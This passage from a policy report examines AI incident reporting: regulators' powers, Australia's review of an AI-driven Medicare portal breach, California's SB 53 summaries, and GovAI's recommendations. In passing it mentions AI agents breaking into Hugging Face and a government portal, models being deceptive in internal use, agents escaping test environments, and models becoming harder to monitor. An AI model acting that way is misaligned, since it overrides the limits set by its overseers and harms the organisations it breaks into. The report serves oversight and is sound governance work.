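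These accounts come from the companies themselves, which do not appear to have published incident rates from before and after the changes. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much the changes helped.

### Where the process fails

The validators who approved a model often don't handle its incidents. Lawyers file the report and engineers repair the fault, so the validators may not hear about the incident until the next scheduled review. A simple safeguard is to notify them automatically whenever staff add a log entry under the model's inventory number.

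Responsibilities also need to be clear. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the Code requires developers to assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Developers must also give the people responsible adequate resources, including access to information. In Singapore, the 2024 review *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* found that several banks had set up forums where risk, legal, technology and business staff oversee AI together. These forums can reveal gaps between departments, but each corrective action still needs one person responsible for it.

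Vendors may withhold information that reviewers need. Singapore's financial institutions will be accountable for AI that third parties develop or operate, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). The Prudential Regulation Authority expects firms to monitor a vendor's model using their own outcomes, which a bank can do without seeing the code. The bank needs the vendor's help to find the causes of incidents, so its contract should require the vendor to explain them and disclose similar incidents at other customers. If the vendor refuses, the bank should treat the missing information as a reason to raise the model's risk rating and tighten its limits.

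A repair can prevent a repeat of the last incident but fail in slightly different cases. The safeguards that Wang and colleagues tested likewise failed more often once the scenarios changed. The bank should therefore keep some of its test applications secret from the provider and replace them regularly. If the provider has seen every test, a perfect result may mean only that it has corrected those cases.

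Corrective actions can also stay open for years, especially when a temporary measure works well enough. The bank could keep relying on the loan officer who checks foreign documents and never repair the system. Under the UK principles, firms should set triggers for revalidating and repairing a model when adjustments to its results continue for a long time. An expiry date on the approval has a similar effect if the system's owner cannot extend it alone. The bank should close an action only when it has the evidence specified in the approval, not just because the provider says the fault is fixed.

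## How incident reports change rules and supervision

An authority that receives an incident report may be able to question the company, investigate, order a repair, warn others or change the rules. The main AI laws differ in which of these powers they grant. By early December 2026, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic questions but had not used its stronger powers against them.

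### From triage to a new rule

Staff at the authority first sort the reports. Some need a response within hours, some belong with another authority, and many matter only as part of a pattern. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which Wei and Heim describe, gives companies a single contact point for many kinds of accident. It passes reports of environmental damage to the environment agency and reports of railway accidents to the railway regulator. An AI developer in the United States has no such contact point, and may have to work out whether to call a state office, a federal agency or the organisation its agent broke into.

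What happens after sorting depends on the law. The table compares two AI regimes with US vehicle safety law, which is much older.

| Step | European Commission (models with systemic risk) | California (SB 53) | NHTSA (vehicles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand more information | Yes | No power in SB 53 | Yes |
| Test or investigate the product | Yes, including through outside experts | No power in SB 53 | Yes |
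| Require a repair or withdrawal | Yes | No power in SB 53 | Yes, including a recall |
| Seek or impose a fine | Yes | Yes, through the Attorney General | Yes |
| Warn other companies | No duty | No duty | Recalls and crash data are public |
| Publish a regular summary | No duty | Yes, every year | Crash data every month |

If a provider's answers are insufficient, the Commission can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then ask the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it, and can fine a provider that refuses. National authorities will have comparable powers over high-risk systems once the rules for those systems apply.

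In California, Cal OES must review developers' reports, but SB 53 does not let it demand logs or order a repair. The Attorney General may have general investigative powers that help. A developer could still meet its duty to report by reporting a deceptive model on time, even if it changed nothing.

The lack of any duty to warn other companies may be the most serious gap. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport narrowly missed a mountain because they had misunderstood how low their clearance allowed them to fly. United warned its own pilots, but six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The US aviation regulator created its confidential reporting system soon afterwards so that such warnings would reach every airline. AI developers still depend on voluntary disclosure for such warnings.

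Changing the rules usually takes longest. California's legislature would have to amend SB 53 to cover near misses, whereas New York's new office can add reporting requirements by regulation. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo responding to New York's rules, that open models and agents urgently need independent incident reporting too. They cite a University of Toronto demonstration in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm (a program that spreads between devices) and adapt its strategy as it spread.

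The developer of a downloadable model often cannot see what people do with it, so reports would have to come from users, victims and researchers. Few of them are likely to contact an authority unprompted. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a product problem reported it to the retailer or service provider 81% of the time and to a government agency 10% of the time.

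### A recall that began with minor crashes

In May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo's driverless taxis after learning of 22 incidents, most of them collisions. Waymo had reported some of these under the crash-reporting order, and NHTSA found others in public sources. Several taxis had hit gates, chains or parked vehicles that a competent driver would have avoided.

A year later, Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 vehicles. The company had identified 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers between 2022 and 2024. None had injured anyone, so a reporting threshold based on injury would have excluded all of them.

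The recall is weaker evidence that the investigation caused the repair. Waymo had finished installing better software by the end of 2024, about five months before it filed the recall, and might have done so even without the investigation. But the investigation was already open when Waymo introduced the new software, and the recall put the defect and the remedy on the public record.

Crash reports can also show whether a repair worked. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger driver warnings to its Autopilot system. Four months later, NHTSA opened a second inquiry, partly because cars with the update were still crashing. A regulator that received only one report per failure and no later data would have had to rely on Tesla's assurance that the fix was adequate.

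### The European Commission's questions

The Commission's AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), it did so after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

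Uuk notes that by late November the Commission had asked for more information, covering the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, and reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If monitoring is getting harder, companies will detect fewer incidents, and reporting duties will produce less information even if every company complies.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the October requests as an investigation, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to open them in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies.

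The Act's research exemption may limit what the Commission can do. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such research. A formal case would at least give the companies a reason to contest the point and the Commission a reason to explain its position. The answer will affect future reporting, because a developer that believes its internal tests are exempt has little legal reason to report incidents that occur in them.

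Several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell want the Commission to go further. According to Uuk, their open letter calls for the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check what companies tell it, for example about computing power and test results. This is reasonable, because the Commission's questions are only useful if it can recognise an incomplete answer.

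### Australia's review of the Medicare breach

The Australian government commissioned a review in September 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed that its model had entered the Medicare statistics portal. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet ran the review with security agencies, the country's AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations and accepted them all.

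PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* calls the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate, but the company's later cooperation constructive. It also criticises the government, whose well-tested procedures for malicious cyberattacks were not designed to identify and handle a novel incident of this kind. Because officials were unsure whether the event was new, they did not consider its wider implications early enough.

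A reporting duty alone would not have solved that second problem, because a prompt report is of little use if the official who receives it files it as a routine website vulnerability. The review therefore calls for technical agencies to share information with the National Cyber Security Coordinator faster, and for agencies responsible for other kinds of emergency to reconsider how AI could affect their plans.

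The reporting recommendations are more cautious than some headlines implied. Under Recommendation 3, the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. Under Recommendation 4, it should explore ways to support timely reports of incidents and near misses. One option is to protect companies that disclose them, following Australia's "limited use" rules, which restrict how the government may use information that companies share about cyberattacks.

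Recommendation 8 asks officials to examine criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation, and a possible offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent an AI model from causing harm. The government would have to draft this carefully alongside recommendation 4, because a company that faces prosecution for the underlying failure may not report it, even if the report would have some protection.

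Ministers have promised more than the review asked for. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), the government plans a new AI safety regulator with power to enforce significant penalties, and legislation in 2027. It is considering six duties for AI companies:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
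- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to updated standards and rules.

The prime minister did not directly answer when asked whether the June breach would have violated the proposed laws. Legislators should settle that question before they adopt a definition. As far as anyone knows, the breach exposed no personal medical records, so a threshold based on serious harm could exclude the event that prompted the proposed laws.

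A parliamentary committee had already proposed a different approach in October. It wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). These experts could notice events that a company misses or prefers to interpret as harmless. But Australia hosts few leading developers, so it would need cooperation from them or from other governments. OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the committee that the company would support mandatory reporting in Australia.

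### California's first annual summary

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must produce its first annual summary of critical safety incidents by 1 January 2027. The summary goes to the legislature and covers only incidents that the office has reviewed since its previous report, according to the entry *Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* in the state's register of agency reports. An incident reported in late December 2026 may therefore not appear in a summary until 2028.

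The information must be anonymous and aggregated, and must not compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Anonymity will be difficult with so few companies. If the summary mentioned two incidents of deception during internal use, readers who follow the industry might guess which companies were involved. The office may therefore publish little more than the total number of incidents.

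That total could be zero, because officials decided that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the threshold, and the other incidents made public in 2026 probably did not either. A zero would mean that the office had reviewed no qualifying incident, but it would not show whether the companies had behaved safely, misread the law or missed an incident.

The summary would be more useful if it also gave the number of reports received, the number staff judged to be below the threshold, and the usual delay between an incident and its report. Cal OES can calculate the delay because developers must give the date of the incident. None of these figures would reveal how a model works. A high number of reports below the threshold would give legislators a reason to reconsider the definition.

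### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, published a policy brief on these weaknesses in September 2026. It argues that the public learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, victims and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. The table pairs the brief's seven recommendations with weaknesses that the 2026 incidents exposed.

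| Recommendation | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before the Hugging Face break-in and had no clear duty to report it |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The break-in and the Medicare breach both began in internal work, part of which EU law may exempt |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | Investigations were voluntary and limited, and left important questions unanswered |
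| Make it easier to attribute an agent's actions | OpenAI identified its models as the intruders five days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Investigators cannot explain an agent's behaviour if the company has deleted its logs |
| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | Companies may stay silent if a report exposes them to penalties |
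| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | A company can file a report without repairing anything or warning anyone |

Independent investigation depends on preserved data. To limit the cost and the intrusion on users' privacy, a law could set a short minimum retention period for all agent logs and a longer one once anyone suspects an incident.

The obvious model for the investigator is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but has no regulatory power. Wei and Heim report that its independence and its inclusion of outside parties have made investigations more collaborative. Companies also take part because this gives them access to information about the accident. METR's investigation of OpenAI had some of this independence but depended on OpenAI's permission. A company that expects damaging findings can refuse permission or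 narrow the investigation's scope.

Safe harbours carry the greatest risk of abuse, so a trial is sensible. US aviation offers a narrow form of this protection. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but crimes and accidents are not covered. A similar rule for AI could protect a developer that promptly reports unauthorised access by an agent. Victims could still sue, and regulators could still punish false statements.

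The last recommendation would probably do the most to prevent repeat incidents. On a fixed date, the authority should ask for evidence that the repair worked, as the hypothetical bank does before it renews a model's approval.

### Whether reporting reduces harm

Wei and Heim examined nine safety-critical US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Eight have reporting systems beyond independent databases. This shows that reporting is normal where failures can kill people. It doesn't show whether reporting works, because the researchers chose industries with well-developed systems and didn't compare them with industries that lack such systems.

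The best statistical evidence comes from data breaches, because US states adopted notification laws at different times and researchers could compare them. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used state data from 2002 to 2009 and estimated that these laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. A later study by Kesari, cited by Wei and Heim, found that complaints fell by 10.1% after states required reports to their attorneys general. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had taken the encryption key. Kesari found that complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

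These effects are modest but worthwhile, and the loophole result suggests that the wording of a threshold matters. However, the studies rely on what victims reported, which may differ from the actual harm. They also probably measure caution more than learning, because a company that must admit a breach has a reason to improve its security whether or not any official reads the report.

Evidence that organisations learn from reports is weaker. Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey (2015) reviewed 43 studies of incident reporting in healthcare. They found some evidence that reports led hospitals to change procedures, but little evidence that reporting improved patient outcomes or organisational culture. Similarly, in the US hospital audits, recording improved but harm hardly fell.

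Aviation's confidential incident reporting system is the most admired, but nobody can say how much it improved safety, because flying became safer after 1975 for many reasons, including better aircraft and training. Wei and Heim cite research showing that the reports revealed hazards that other sources had missed. They also report that some railway companies left a system modeled on aviation's because they thought it was ineffective. People are unlikely to keep reporting if nothing appears to change.

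A simple calculation shows why collecting more reports may achieve less than using them better. Suppose that companies report half of all incidents, the authority analyses a fifth of those reports, half of the analyses lead to a repair, and 80% of the repairs work:

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04

In this invented example, only 4% of incidents lead to a working repair. If companies reported every incident, the figure would rise to 8%. If reporting stayed the same but the authority analysed every report, it would rise to 20%. One good repair can prevent many repeats, so an authority does not need to analyse every report and should concentrate on those that may share a cause.

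### Cost, duplication, secrecy and staff

A first notice costs little if it contains only a few facts. Monitoring, investigation and legal advice cost much more, but a responsible developer would pay for most of the monitoring and investigation anyway. Legal costs depend partly on how clearly the law defines an incident. Wei and Heim describe how car makers exploited unclear rules about which defect documents they had to give NHTSA. One manufacturer later issued a voluntary recall for the problems the agency had identified. A clear threshold would save honest companies money and make it harder for evasive ones to dispute what they must report.

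Duplication is a stronger objection, since a single failure can require reports to several authorities. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) draws on reporting systems in other sectors to propose a combined approach for the United States. A shared standard for report contents would let a company enter the basic facts once and add what each authority needs. Legislators could go further and accept a report under one law as compliance with another, as the three state laws already allow for equivalent federal rules.

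Companies also fear that reports will reveal trade secrets or show attackers how to repeat an incident. Wei and Heim distinguish details of security weaknesses, which can be dangerous to share, from information about safety hazards, which others need to learn from. An authority could tell other developers that agents had escaped a test environment through a particular type of software component, and withhold the exact commands until the component was fixed. Keeping the whole report secret protects the company, but its competitors then have to discover the same weakness themselves.

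The shortage of staff is the hardest objection to answer. Suppose an authority receives 2,000 reports a year and spends 30 minutes on each first reading. That takes 1,000 hours, less than a year's work for one full-time employee. Investigating 1% of the reports for 400 hours each would take another 8,000 hours, or about five employees. Investigators who understand frontier models are also scarce, and AI companies can pay them far more than a state office can.

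Fees from developers, which will fund New York's office, are one solution. Outside experts and a body shared by several states or countries could also help. An authority that still cannot investigate every serious report should collect fewer routine details and keep its staff for events that could recur elsewhere. However, it may not want to admit that it cannot keep up. Wei and Heim warn that regulators sometimes avoid soliciting reports because a large number of incidents would reflect badly on them, but an independent body has less reason to keep the numbers low.
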